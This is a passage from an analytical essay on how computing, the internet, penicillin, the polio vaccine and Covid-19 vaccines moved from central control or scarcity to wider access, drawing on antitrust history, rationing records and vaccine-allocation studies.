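According to Wiener, who reported on the computer industry, the decree gave rise to independent businesses that leased and traded IBM machines. IBM remained dominant, with about 70 percent of the computer market in the 1960s. The decree seems to have helped people who wanted to own, repair or resell IBM computers more than companies that wanted to build rival ones.

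IBM also included software, training and engineers' help in the price of its machines. An independent company with a better program had to persuade customers to pay for it when they had already paid for IBM's. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services. The government had filed a second antitrust suit that January, but this was probably only one of IBM's reasons, because the company was also worried about the growing cost of writing software. The change made it easier for an independent software industry to develop.

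### What cheap chips did

The price of computing kept falling during the IBM litigation. Moravec (1998) estimates in *Robot* that the computing power available for $1,000 rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling about every two years. At that rate, computing power that cost $1 million would cost about $1,000 twenty years later. This decline did not require anyone who held the technology to release it, or a court to order them to.

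Minicomputers were the first result. In 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation began selling its PDP-8 for about $18,000, which a laboratory or a single department could afford. In 1971 Intel put a computer's whole central processor on one chip, called a microprocessor. By 1975 hobbyists could buy the Altair, a computer kit built around a microprocessor, for about $400. The Census Bureau found that about 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51 percent had one in 2000.

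Institutions mattered here too, though mostly by deciding who could sell the cheap machines and what people could do with them. Intel designed its first microprocessor for Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, which had exclusive rights to the chip until it gave them up in exchange for better terms. Intel could then sell the chip to anyone. Microsoft's first product, a version of BASIC for the Altair, was possible partly because Kemeny and Kurtz had let others copy the language. Bell's transistor licences had earlier helped create the industry that made the chips.

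Comparing IBM's product lines helps separate the effects of institutions from those of falling prices. Cheaper chips reached all its products, from personal computers to mainframes. In January 1996 the court ended the parts of the decree that covered personal computers and workstations, after the government decided that customers no longer needed those protections. For mainframes, the U.S. Department of Justice thought IBM might still have market power over some customers and agreed only to phase out the remaining protections by July 2001. Many of these customers had programs that would have been expensive to move to another make of computer, whereas someone buying a first personal computer could choose freely.

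Computers reached homes mainly because prices fell, while open designs and court orders mostly increased the number of companies that could make, program and service them. Owners of personal computers could also decide what their machines ran and who used them, which time-sharing users could not. Know-how spread less evenly, since millions of people learned to program but only a few companies could make an advanced microprocessor.

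### The science agency's network

Supercomputers, the fastest scientific machines of the day, were still too expensive for most universities in the 1980s, and some researchers travelled abroad to use one. The National Science Foundation paid for five supercomputer centres and, in 1985 and 1986, for a network to connect them to one another and to a national laboratory for atmospheric research. The network soon became congested, and in 1987 the agency chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and the telephone company MCI.

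Merit Network's final report, *NSFNET*, puts the NSF's contribution to the main network, or backbone, at $57.9 million over seven and a half years. The state of Michigan added $5 million, and IBM and MCI gave more staff and equipment than they had promised. The number of smaller networks connected to the backbone grew from 217 in July 1988 to 50,766 in April 1995, in 93 countries. The NSF's contribution comes to about $1,140 per connected network, not counting its grants to regional and campus networks or the other partners' spending.

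The NSF first set out to give researchers access to supercomputers, and soon widened that aim to connecting universities generally. It had not planned to build a worldwide public network, and its acceptable use policy restricted the backbone to research and education. The Living Internet's *NSFNET* quotes a March 1991 revision that admitted companies' research arms, but only for "open scholarly communication and research".

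The restriction caused trouble for the regional networks that connected universities to the backbone. Ellen Hoffman, a manager at Merit, gave the example of Ford Motor wanting to join the Michigan network. Ford's ordinary business traffic could not cross the backbone, so the network's managers had to consider whether to build a second one just for companies. But the restriction also left paying business customers for private firms to serve.

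In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run the backbone. The following year ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary to sell commercial service. Two private providers, PSI and AlterNet, complained that the NSF was competing unfairly. Their complaint had merit, because ANS had government money and the best-known network in the country. ANS's president replied that income from companies would help pay for a better network for universities.

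According to a workshop report published by the RFC Editor, Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, distinguished commercialization from privatization. Commercialization meant letting businesses use the network and sell services on it, while privatization meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidising it. He suggested that the government could begin by moving its subsidy from the companies that supplied the network to the institutions that used it, which would create customers for private suppliers.

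The NSF's 1993 plan offered regional networks four years of shrinking funding to buy connections from commercial providers. Any provider that took their business had to connect to the others at new exchange points. The plan covered only the ordinary internet, and the agency kept a separate high-speed network for its supercomputer centres and for research.

The regional networks were supposed to leave the NSFNET backbone by 31 October 1994, but Harris and Gerich (1996), in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service*, report that none met the deadline. One missed it by a day, and others by three or four months. New providers were slow to install connections, some regional networks were reluctant to leave, and once or twice a network that had moved had to return temporarily. In early 1995 Merit began sending irrevocable 60-day termination notices. When it announced a test disconnection for 21 April,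 several networks replied that they would lose their internet service completely.

The NSF shut down the backbone on 30 April 1995. It had good reason to, since it earned no profit from the network, its agreement with Merit was expiring, and Wolff saw no need for a science agency to keep paying for something that companies now sold. Private providers were already selling access by the early 1990s, so nobody can say how much later the public internet would have arrived without the NSF's network. The handover did not spread control very widely, at least among the regional networks. According to Harris and Gerich, most of them chose Sprint or MCI, and MCI had learned the business as a partner in the public network.

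## Central rationing of penicillin and the polio vaccine

A shortage is a reason for central control only until factories make enough, whereas owners of electric and telephone networks could go on claiming for decades that one supplier was cheaper than two. The United States ran short of penicillin during the Second World War and of the polio vaccine in the mid-1950s. Both times several companies made the medicine, and the argument was mainly about who should receive it first.

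### Who received penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and a team at Oxford under Howard Florey turned its active substance, penicillin, into a drug in 1940. According to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution*, one of the team's first patients, a policeman with an infected scratch, began to recover but died after the supply ran out. Welch estimated in *Certification of Antibiotics* that the United States had too little penicillin to treat a single case in 1941 and probably too little to treat a hundred in 1942.

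The case for central control of penicillin was strong because the armed forces expected large numbers of infected wounds, and nobody knew how much of the drug to give or which infections it would cure. If any doctor could have bought it, much of the supply would have gone to patients whose treatment did not help answer those questions.

For a year and a half, a committee of the National Research Council gave penicillin to only 22 specialists. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penicillin and the American Public*, they could use it only for certain infections that the older sulfa drugs had failed to cure. An army trial on war wounds followed in April 1943. By August, 500 patients had received penicillin, nearly all of them soldiers. The results gave doctors better evidence about the dose and persuaded the military to support mass production.

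In July 1943 the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, took over the whole supply of penicillin and divided it among the army, the navy, the Public Health Service and medical research. Civilians could get it only from the research share, and Chester Keefer, the Boston professor who chaired the committee, decided which civilians received it.

Keefer's best-known refusal was to Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago who had written to Eleanor Roosevelt for help. Time's *Rush on Penicillin* reported that doctors thought the drug could not save her because the infection had reached her heart. She died. Doctors soon began curing some heart infections with much larger doses than the committee had been willing to use on them. Keefer's decision was reasonable given the evidence he had, but that evidence was poor partly because penicillin was scarce.

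Keefer and his superior, A. N. Richards, also tried to limit what the public knew about penicillin. Richards thought it cruel to raise hopes when nearly all of the drug was going to soldiers. The Office of War Information disagreed, arguing that informed citizens would support the war more willingly. Newspapers printed stories of dying children anyway, and families wrote to the president. One Baltimore woman wrote that she had given the country two sons and asked for penicillin to save her husband. Most doctors knew little more about penicillin than she did, so few people outside the committee could judge whether it was choosing well.

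### How new factories ended the shortage

Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley had gone to the United States in 1941 to find someone who could make penicillin in quantity. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Heatley and the government's scientists found that the mould yielded more in a liquid rich in nitrogen. They also began to grow it submerged in deep tanks, whereas earlier producers had used shallow vessels. Later the laboratory found a far more productive strain on a cantaloupe from a local market. It passed the strain and the methods to other researchers and to companies, according to the USDA's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*.

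Drug companies were reluctant to build factories before the full clinical trials, and some feared that antitrust law would forbid them to cooperate. The head of a federal agency promised them an exemption. Pfizer, which already made citric acid by fermentation, bought a disused ice factory in the autumn of 1943 and turned it into the first deep-tank penicillin plant. Most of its rivals had built shallow-pan plants, but the largest rivals switched to tanks when they learned of Pfizer's results. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* (Barber, 2024) describes how the government also forced companies to license their penicillin patents to it.

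According to Welch, 20 American manufacturers made nearly all of the world's penicillin. HistoryNet puts their output at 21 billion units in 1943, 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945. Welch reports output by weight and, for some years, its value at the factory.

| Year | Pounds produced | Value ($ million) | Value per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 29 | 3 | $103,000 |
| 1944 | 3,200 | n/a | n/a |
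| 1945 | 14,000 | n/a | n/a |
| 1951 | 636,000 | 137 | $215 |
| 1953 | 756,000 | 58 | $77 |
| 1954 | 860,000 | 63 | $73 |

The War Production Board relaxed its control as output grew. In May 1944 it allowed limited sales through hospitals. A month later, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*, the civilian supply doubled and 1,000 more hospitals received the drug. By July about 2,000 "depot" hospitals were distributing it. In March 1945, before the war ended and less than two years after taking control, the board released penicillin for ordinary commercial sale.

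The board gave up control quickly for three reasons. It did not sell penicillin, so it lost no income by doing so. Anyone could see from the output figures that the shortage was ending. Because 20 companies already knew how to make the drug, they could start supplying pharmacies at once, without waiting for a court ruling or a licence.

Britain's experience suggests that production mattered more than the rationing system. The British government also restricted civilian use, but its factories mostly copied the Oxford team's early methods, and the Royal Navy grew the mould in empty gin bottles. In 1944 the United States made forty times as much. Britain kept its restrictions until the summer of 1946, about a year after most Americans could buy penicillin at a pharmacy. (British industry was also under much more strain, so better methods alone might not have closed the gap.)

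The price of penicillin fell from $20 a dose in July 1943 to 55 cents three years later. During the shortage the manufacturers did not really compete, Welch says, because they could sell everything they made. Competition became intense in 1951, and by late 1955 the army was paying less than 2 cents per 100,000 units. Only nine manufacturers remained by then, and four of them made about 70 percent of the country's supply.

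Newer antibiotics stayed expensive. Welch's figures for 1953 work out at $328 a pound for tetracycline and similar drugs, more than four times the value of a pound of penicillin. The number of people a pound can treat varies by drug, and the newer ones may have cost more to make. But federal regulators suspected that a lack of competition kept prices high, and later accused Pfizer and other companies of monopolising tetracycline, as Time's *Dissent on Wonder Drugs* reported.

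### Penicillin abroad

Foreigners waited longer than Americans for penicillin. In June 1944 the United States was making 95 percent of the world's supply and allocating less than 1 percent of its output for use abroad, according to the Evening Post's *Penicillin for Civilians* (1944). Exports grew after that, but know-how spread more slowly. American companies stopped sharing their methods once they could make money from licences and exports, a change the University of Oxford's history dates to 1946.

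The American government sometimes helped other countries make penicillin and sometimes obstructed them. In 1947 the occupation authorities in Japan asked the drug company Merck to teach Japanese firms to make it, and Japan was self-sufficient within about three years. But when the World Health Organization tried to build factories in eastern Europe in 1949, the United States refused to license exports of the extraction machines they needed. Poland gave this as a reason for leaving the organisation. India signed an agreement in 1951 to build a public factory with the organisation's help, and by 1958 the factory met 70 percent of the country's needs. Barber, who favours open sharing of such technology, reports that the United States had pressed India to deal with Merck instead.

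Dutch researchers developed their own production methods during the war and were selling penicillin in 1946, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017). Penicillin would therefore probably have reached the market without the wartime pool of American know-how. But it would have come at least a year or two later, and armies badly needed it during those years.

### The polio trial and the Cutter incident

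Polio can paralyse the muscles, including those used for breathing. In 1952 the United States had 57,879 reported cases and 3,145 deaths, according to the University of Toronto. A private charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for much of the research. The scientists it supported included Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh, who used formaldehyde to kill the virus while leaving it able to provoke immunity.

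The foundation's field trial began in April 1954 and involved about 1.8 million children in 44 states. According to the *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*, the original plan was to vaccinate second-graders whose parents requested it and compare them with all first- and third-graders. But polio mostly struck middle-class families, so if better-off parents were more likely to volunteer their children, the vaccinated group would have started with a higher risk and the vaccine would have looked less effective than it was. Doctors who knew which children had been vaccinated might also have diagnosed them differently.

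In some areas the trial therefore gave volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, and neither the families, the doctors nor the evaluators knew which. Across the whole trial, about 630,000 children received the vaccine or placebo, and over a million more were observed without an injection. The results, announced on 12 April 1955, showed that the vaccine was 60 to 90 percent effective, depending on the type of virus.

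Before the trial results were in, the foundation had promised manufacturers about $9 million for more vaccine to give free to first- and second-graders. It would have lost the money if the trial had failed. Because of the order, manufacturers had vaccine ready when the government licensed it on the day the results were announced, and six companies shipped it quickly.

Within two weeks, children who had received vaccine from one of these companies, Cutter Laboratories of California, were developing polio. Some of its batches contained live virus. *Conquering the Crippler* (Rutty, Barreto and colleagues, 2005) counts 79 vaccinated children who became paralysed. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of vaccine safety fears, reports that 120,000 children received vaccine with live virus, 70,000 had mild polio, 200 were permanently disabled and ten died. It counts over 250 linked polio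 cases, including people who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book of the same name, stresses that the disaster had several causes. Manufacturers did not fully understand how to kill the virus, and their tests were also at fault. A test can miss live virus because it examines only some of the doses. Suppose one dose in a thousand contains live virus, and a perfect test examines 500 doses from a batch. The chance of finding nothing is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61 percent. If a batch of 100,000 doses passes, about 100 people will receive live virus.

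Testing 1,500 doses would reduce the chance of missing the virus to 22 percent. A manufacturer's record is even more informative, because ten such batches in a row would all pass less than 1 percent of the time. But manufacturers only had to send officials the records of batches they wanted to sell, so officials could not see how often Cutter's other batches had failed.

The government tested every batch during the 1954 trial but not after licensing, when companies were producing much more vaccine and parents were desperate for it. On 7 May 1955 the Surgeon General suspended the whole national programme, including vaccine from companies with no known problems. Government scientists reviewed the manufacturers' methods and tightened the tests, and vaccination resumed in July.

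### The dispute over allocation

The suspension worsened an existing shortage. Oveta Culp Hobby, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wanted manufacturers, states and doctors to share out the vaccine voluntarily. Many Democrats in Congress wanted the federal government to control distribution, and some wanted free vaccine for every child. Hobby and her allies thought that would lead to government medicine. Under the resulting compromise, the government divided shipments among the states with the manufacturers' cooperation, and an act of August 1955 initially gave the states about $30 million to buy vaccine.

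Children in the first two grades had first priority for the polio vaccine. The priority group then grew to children aged 5 to 9 and, by July 1956, to everyone under 20, according to Sirken, in *National Participation Trends, 1955-61 in the Poliomyelitis Vaccination Program*. By August 1957, Americans had received about 150 million doses. More than four-fifths of children aged 5 to 14 had received at least one injection, but only 28 percent of infants had. Once supplies were ample, officials recommended vaccination for everyone under 40. The share of this larger group with at least one injection rose from about half in 1957 to 77 percent in September 1961, and the share with three or more rose from almost a third to 67 percent.

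Age priorities did not produce equal access within each age group. Sirken and Brenner, in *Poliomyelitis Vaccination*, analysed a national survey from August 1957 and found that the proportion of people with at least one injection rose with family income at almost every age. It was lower among non-white people, in the South and outside metropolitan areas. The link with income was weaker among non-white people and absent among non-white schoolchildren. Free school clinics may explain that exception, though the survey can't confirm it.

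Reported polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to 5,500 in 1957, then rose again. The biostatistician Bernard Greenberg, quoted in the Chicago Tribune, said that the rate of paralytic polio was about 170 percent higher in 1959 than in 1957. Officials responded by urging more people to get vaccinated, but Greenberg objected to what he saw as unjustified claims about the cause. Polio had always varied greatly from year to year, so neither the first fall nor the later rise reliably measures the vaccine's effect. By 1961 there were only about 1,300 cases, a drop that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain.

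### Canada's single supplier

Canada began vaccinating on 1 April 1955, before the results of the American trial were out. Connaught Laboratories, a nonprofit part of the University of Toronto, made all the vaccine. The federal and provincial governments shared the cost and gave it free to children in the first three grades. Connaught had unusual experience because it had grown all the virus for the American trial, about 3,000 litres, which two American companies then killed and made into vaccine.

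When the United States suspended its programme, Canada's prime minister, Louis St. Laurent, wanted to do the same, but Paul Martin, the health minister, disagreed. Nobody had linked Connaught's vaccine to a case of polio, and Martin sent Connaught's director to investigate the American failure. He then decided on his own authority to continue, and avoided taking the question to cabinet because he feared his colleagues would stop the programme. Vaccination went on without harm, and by June 1956 about 1.8 million Canadian children under ten had been vaccinated, roughly half of that age group.

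Rutty and colleagues present this as a triumph of public health, and in the spring of 1955 it was one. (Sanofi Pasteur, which now owns Connaught, supported their history and employed three of its four authors.) But free vaccine from a public laboratory did not protect Canada from later epidemics. In 1959 Canada had 1,886 paralytic cases, 1,171 of them in Quebec. The national rate was nearly 11 per 100,000 people, about three times the American rate that year. One epidemic year is a poor measure of a programme, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that Canada's system was better in every respect.

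Connaught's safe vaccine is also weak evidence for public ownership. Canada's programme differed from the American one in laboratory ownership and experience, number of suppliers, funding and official supervision, and any of these could explain the better result. Relying on one laboratory was also risky, since a bad batch from Connaught would have left Canada with no other domestic source.

### Central testing and central ownership

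Penicillin is better evidence on this question, because the American government tested it without owning the companies that made it. In September 1943 the Food and Drug Administration began testing every lot for strength, sterility and toxicity, at the request of the armed forces and the War Production Board. The agency started with six technicians and home-made equipment. A July 1945 law made testing compulsory for penicillin sold across state lines, so testing continued after rationing ended. Congress later extended the requirement to several other antibiotics.

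Manufacturers paid for the tests, at an average of 0.07 cents per daily dose. According to Welch, who ran the programme and had reason to defend it, nearly 300 companies used it in its first ten years. They submitted 150,000 batches, of which over 1,000 failed or were withdrawn. The failed and withdrawn batches would have supplied more than 70 million daily doses, about 1 percent of the total. The government dropped the requirement for some preparations when it judged that testing was no longer necessary.

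Private companies also made the vaccine for the 1954 polio trial. The government tested every batch, and there were no reports from the trial of the vaccine causing polio. The trial's two manufacturers may have been more careful than Cutter, and they worked on a smaller scale, so the result can't be attributed to testing alone. Still, the trial and the antibiotics programme show that a government can check a medicine closely without making it or choosing a single company to make it.

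Central testing also makes it more useful to have several suppliers. If each manufacturer has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure, a country with one supplier has a 5 percent chance of losing its whole supply. With six independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent, but a single failure affects only a sixth of the supply. The country gets this benefit only if officials can tell which supplier has failed. In May 1955 American officials were not sure enough that the other five manufacturers' polio vaccine was safe, so they stopped all six.

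### Whether emergencies are a special case

The war made penicillin an unusual case. The military would buy almost any amount at almost any price, companies accepted an antitrust exemption and compulsory licences, and the public put up with refusals it might not have accepted in peacetime. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), the economists Gross and Sampat note that people often cite the wartime research effort as a template for other problems, and they ask where it applies. Penicillin is also a favourable example. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (2025), Gross and Sampat report that wartime medical research as a whole had mixed results, though it had lasting effects after the war.

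The objection is strongest for know-how. Companies shared their penicillin methods during the war, when they had a common customer and legal protection, and stopped soon after it ended. There is little reason to expect competitors in an ordinary market to be as open. Even the polio vaccine case does not show that they would share as much, since it also involved a sense of emergency.

Access to a rationed medicine can also widen without wartime controls. The polio vaccine shortage came in peacetime, without a War Production Board, and priority groups still widened from two school grades to everyone under 40 within about two years. Both medicines had several manufacturers able to expand production, and the officials who allocated the supply did not profit from the shortage. Those conditions can exist without a war, but they are much less likely when the holder of a capability also sells it,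 decides who may have it and judges when the shortage or danger has passed.

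## Covid-19 vaccines and the promise to share after national needs were met

On 8 December 2020, President Trump signed an order giving Americans priority for any Covid-19 vaccine developed in the United States or bought by its government. Once there was enough for every American who wanted it, officials were to help "allies, partners, and others" get it too. The White House's published text, *Ensuring Access to United States Government COVID-19 Vaccines*, set no date or quantity for this sharing and ruled out any legal claim based on the order. Roll Call's *'America First' order unlikely to save vaccines for Americans* (2020) described the order as mostly symbolic because the United States already followed this policy in practice.

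The order relied on an argument that other rich governments also used. Companies are reluctant to build factories for a new vaccine before they know that it works. If rich governments pay for the factories early and take the first doses, they will soon have all they need, and the factories can then supply everyone else. The United States had about 265 million adults, who would need 530 million doses of a two-dose vaccine. Factories making 100 million doses a month could produce that in just over five months, so other countries might not have to wait long. Penicillin had reached American civilians in much this way during the Second World War, though foreigners waited longer.

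### Paying before the results were in

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defense departments, began in the spring of 2020. By November 2020 the government had committed about $12.8 billion to six companies for an initial 600 million doses, according to *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

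Companies usually wait for the results of the last and largest trial before they invest in manufacturing, because most vaccines fail. Warp Speed paid five of the six companies to run the trial and prepare for manufacturing at the same time. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, was to receive $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses, partly in instalments as it reached milestones. It would get $3 more per dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. If the vaccine had failed, the government could have cancelled the contract but would have lost much of what it had already paid. Pfizer agreed to be paid only for doses of an authorised vaccine, so it bore the risk of failure but had a guaranteed buyer.

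Backing several vaccines made it much more likely that at least one would work. If each of six vaccines had an independent 40 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95 percent. The real chances were not independent, since all six vaccines trained the body to recognise the same viral protein. The programme chose vaccines that used different technologies to provoke immunity in order to spread the risk, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). American regulators authorised three of the six by the end of February 2021 and none of the other three that year.

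A government that orders extra doses in case some vaccines fail will have a surplus if enough of them succeed. By April 2021 the United States had ordered 1.2 billion doses, enough for about 650 million people, or two and a half times its adult population. These orders were a sensible precaution for the United States, but they took up places in the queue that other countries could have used.

The contracts also gave American orders priority. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, a supplier must fill "priority-rated" government orders before its other orders and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, gives the example of Catalent, a contract manufacturer that had to stop bottling a drug for thyroid eye disease. Warp Speed's senior lawyer said the government had to make sure companies used the law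 only to fill American orders.

The programme worked very well for Americans. In February 2021 the United States became the first economy outside China to have 100 million doses, and by the end of April it had more than 250 million.

### COVAX at the back of the queue

Many people feared that rich countries would buy up the vaccine, as they had in the influenza pandemic of 2009. To prevent this, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two other international bodies set up COVAX in April 2020. One of them was Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and it managed the purchasing. COVAX was to combine orders from as many countries as possible and negotiate with manufacturers as one buyer. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries.

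COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 (Gavi, 2023). The 92 poorer countries were to get 950 million, enough for about 20 percent of their people, roughly the share who were health workers, old or otherwise at high risk. Another 950 million were for the richer members, and 100 million were for people whom no government would vaccinate, such as refugees.

COVAX made its first international delivery, to Ghana, on 24 February 2021 and reached 100 countries within 42 days. This was unusually fast, since poor countries often wait years for a new vaccine, but the 100 countries had received only 38 million doses in total. COVAX relied on the Serum Institute of India, a private company, for most of the poorer countries' supply. In April 2021, during a devastating wave of infections, India in effect banned vaccine exports, and it did not resume deliveries to COVAX until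 November.

Medical Xpress' *Covax eyes vaccines for just 20% of people in poor nations* (2021) reported that in September 2021 COVAX cut its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses. It missed that forecast too. Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022) gave a provisional total of about 910 million doses by 30 December, a third of which had arrived that month. Later counts are slightly higher and include 833 million doses for the 92 poorer countries, or 88 percent of their target. COVAX delivered the rest of that target by mid-January.

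COVAX came close to its annual target for poorer countries but was far behind for most of the year, when the doses would have been most useful. In *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, which Gavi commissioned, Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) conclude that COVAX could not compete with rich countries' buying power. Its designers had expected those countries to make their own deals as well, but not on such a scale. COVAX also had little cash in 2020, although Cooper and colleagues could not establish that this delayed its deliveries.

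Some of the doses arrived close to expiry, and many of the poorest countries lacked the staff and refrigeration to use large, sudden deliveries. At the start of 2022, 34 of the 92 countries had vaccinated less than 10 percent of their people. By the end of that year, average coverage across the COVAX-supported countries had reached 54 percent, well above the original aim.

### What the delay cost in lives

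Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, inferring how easily the virus was spreading at each point. They then reran the model without vaccines and compared the number of deaths. They also estimated how many more deaths would have been prevented if every country had met WHO's end-of-2021 target, fully vaccinating at least 40 percent of its eligible people, by 8 December 2021.

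| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated, 8 December 2021 | Deaths prevented | Further deaths prevented at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 8.0 million | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 4.2 million | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 7.4 million | 348,000 |
| Low | 3.6% | 180,000 | 200,000 |

Vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in total. Meeting WHO's target would have prevented about 600,000 more, and meeting COVAX's 20 percent target in the poorer countries would have prevented about 157,000 more. These figures exclude China. Meanwhile, roughly 340 million people, about 4 percent of the world's population, had already received a booster. That was more than ten times the number of people fully vaccinated in low-income countries.

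The estimate of 19.8 million is probably too high, because Watson and colleagues assumed people and governments would have behaved the same without vaccines, when many countries would surely have kept restrictions longer. The figures for low-income countries are especially uncertain, because many deaths there go unrecorded. Watson and colleagues used estimates of all deaths above the normal level. When they used only officially reported Covid deaths, the number prevented in low-income countries fell from 180,000 to 20,000, and the worldwide total fell to 14.4 million. They also assumed the risk of dying from an infection at a given age was the same in every country.

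The estimate of an extra 600,000 lives, only 3 percent of the total, probably understates the harm from unequal access because it reflects the shortage of doses but largely leaves out their late arrival. To model the 40 percent target, Watson and colleagues multiplied each country's actual vaccinations by a constant across the year, so a country that received most of its doses in the autumn still receives most of them then. Gavi's figures for COVAX suggest that lateness mattered. COVAX supplied 24 percent of the doses that the poorer countries received by late 2021 but accounted for only 13 percent of the deaths that vaccines prevented there.

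The model also adds doses for poor countries without taking any from rich ones, so it can't show what redistribution would have achieved. Vaccination prevented an average of 46 deaths per 10,000 doses in high-income countries and 26 in low-income countries, partly because rich countries had more effective vaccines and older populations. But the average for rich countries includes first doses for the very old, which prevent far more deaths than boosters for healthy young adults. Sending some of those boosters to poor countries would very likely have saved lives overall.

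### Whether national spending created supply for others

Defenders of the early purchases can reply that many of the doses would not have existed without those purchases. This is almost certainly true for Moderna, which had no commercial factory of its own and could hardly have paid for production before its trial ended. The claim is less clear for Pfizer, which built its American capacity with its own money. But Pfizer had a large government order, and its German partner BioNTech received €475 million from Germany and the European Union. Together, the four main Western vaccines could have inoculated about 3 billion people by the end of 2021. Bown cites estimates that Warp Speed should have spent more than three times as much and backed 27 vaccines, so the mistake may have been spending too little.

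Other countries did eventually benefit from American factories, which made roughly 1 billion doses in 2021 and sent more than half of them abroad. But American production grew much less than one would expect from the argument for early buying. The European Union overtook the United States in total output in May 2021, and India did in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses and Indian plants 1.6 billion.

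Bad luck was part of the reason. One contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, had to close its plant for four months because of poor manufacturing practices, and about 300 million doses were destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired. But Bown points to a more basic problem with incentives. A company that builds enough capacity to vaccinate the world quickly helps to end the pandemic, and then owns factories that nobody needs. A government could have paid companies to build them anyway, but the American government did not, partly because companies were already making enormous profits and further subsidies would have angered the public. In July 2021 it ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX but did not require Pfizer to expand, so the order had to wait behind earlier orders.

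The rules that gave Americans priority may also have limited production. Suppliers of materials such as bioreactor bags could not charge more for a priority-rated order, which gave them less reason to expand. Foreign manufacturers ran short of materials, and the Serum Institute's chief executive accused the United States of imposing an export embargo. Bown says there was none, but suppliers had to serve the American orders first. In June 2021 the US government removed the priority rating from three companies whose vaccines it had not authorised.

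In December 2020, President Trump promised to share vaccines after Americans' needs were met. President Biden later announced that every American adult would be eligible for vaccination by 1 May 2021. That November, officials let the African Union take the American place in Moderna's queue, explaining that the country had plenty of doses for first courses and boosters. Few people had been thinking about boosters when Trump made his promise, and the government was free to count them among Americans' needs.

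Rich countries can pay early without claiming all the early doses. Suppose factories make 100 million doses in the first month, 200 million in the second and so on, and rich countries have ordered 1 billion. If they take everything first, they have all their doses after four months and poor countries have none. If a fifth of production goes to poor countries from the start, they have 200 million doses after four months, enough to protect 100 million of the people at highest risk, and rich countries get the last of their order about two weeks later. American taxpayers might have been less willing to pay on those terms, but a two-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice.

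### Sharing doses and sharing production

A country that can make its own vaccine doesn't have to wait for a donor to decide it can spare doses. The most successful attempt to spread production during the pandemic was in India. In June 2020 AstraZeneca, which was developing Oxford University's vaccine, licensed the Serum Institute to make it for low- and middle-income countries. AstraZeneca also taught the company its methods, under an agreement that Gavi and the Gates Foundation helped arrange. In 2021 the Serum Institute made about 1.4 billion doses, 40 percent more than all the American plants combined.

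Most of the Serum Institute's doses stayed in India while exports were halted. More than 80 percent of India's vaccinations in 2021 used the institute's version of the vaccine, and Gavi estimates that the country's vaccination campaign prevented 3.6 million deaths that year. Keeping the doses in India still shared the vaccine widely, since India is a lower-middle-income country with about a sixth of the world's people. But African countries had been counting on doses from the same factories. The licence had spread know-how to India, whose government then put its own people first, as the American government had.

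The American government could not have offered the other vaccines in the same way, because it did not own them. GAO reports that the companies had developed most of the technology before Warp Speed began and kept the rights to their formulas and methods. Five of the six contracts let the government bring in another manufacturer, but only if the original company gave up on its vaccine or went bankrupt, and the replacement could sell only to the United States. COVAX did not make technology transfer a priority, apart from its deal with the Serum Institute.

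In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents and other protections on Covid vaccines, tests and treatments. WTO members argued over the request until June 2022. They then agreed that for five years developing countries could authorise companies to make patented Covid vaccines without the patent owner's consent, and could export more of them than the usual rules allow. The decision did not cover tests or treatments, and it did not oblige anyone to teach the manufacturing methods. By then vaccines were no longer scarce, and no country is known to have used the decision to produce vaccines.

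Patents were probably not the main obstacle for mRNA vaccines like Moderna's. Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid vaccine patents during the pandemic, but nobody outside its own network began selling copies. From 2021, a WHO programme based in South Africa tried to supply the missing know-how. Moderna declined to help, so scientists at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, worked from published information. They had made a version of Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory by early 2022 and began training manufacturers in other countries. But demand collapsed before any of those manufacturers could bring a Covid vaccine to market, and the programme turned to other diseases.

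AstraZeneca's help can't explain all of the difference between the two results. The Serum Institute was already one of the world's largest vaccine makers, used a more familiar technology and started a year earlier. Still, as with Bell's transistor, the manufacturers who learned from the inventor started producing quickly. Manufacturers also needed customers. In 2022 Aspen, a large South African company, obtained a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand in Africa but received no orders.

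### The Pandemic Agreement

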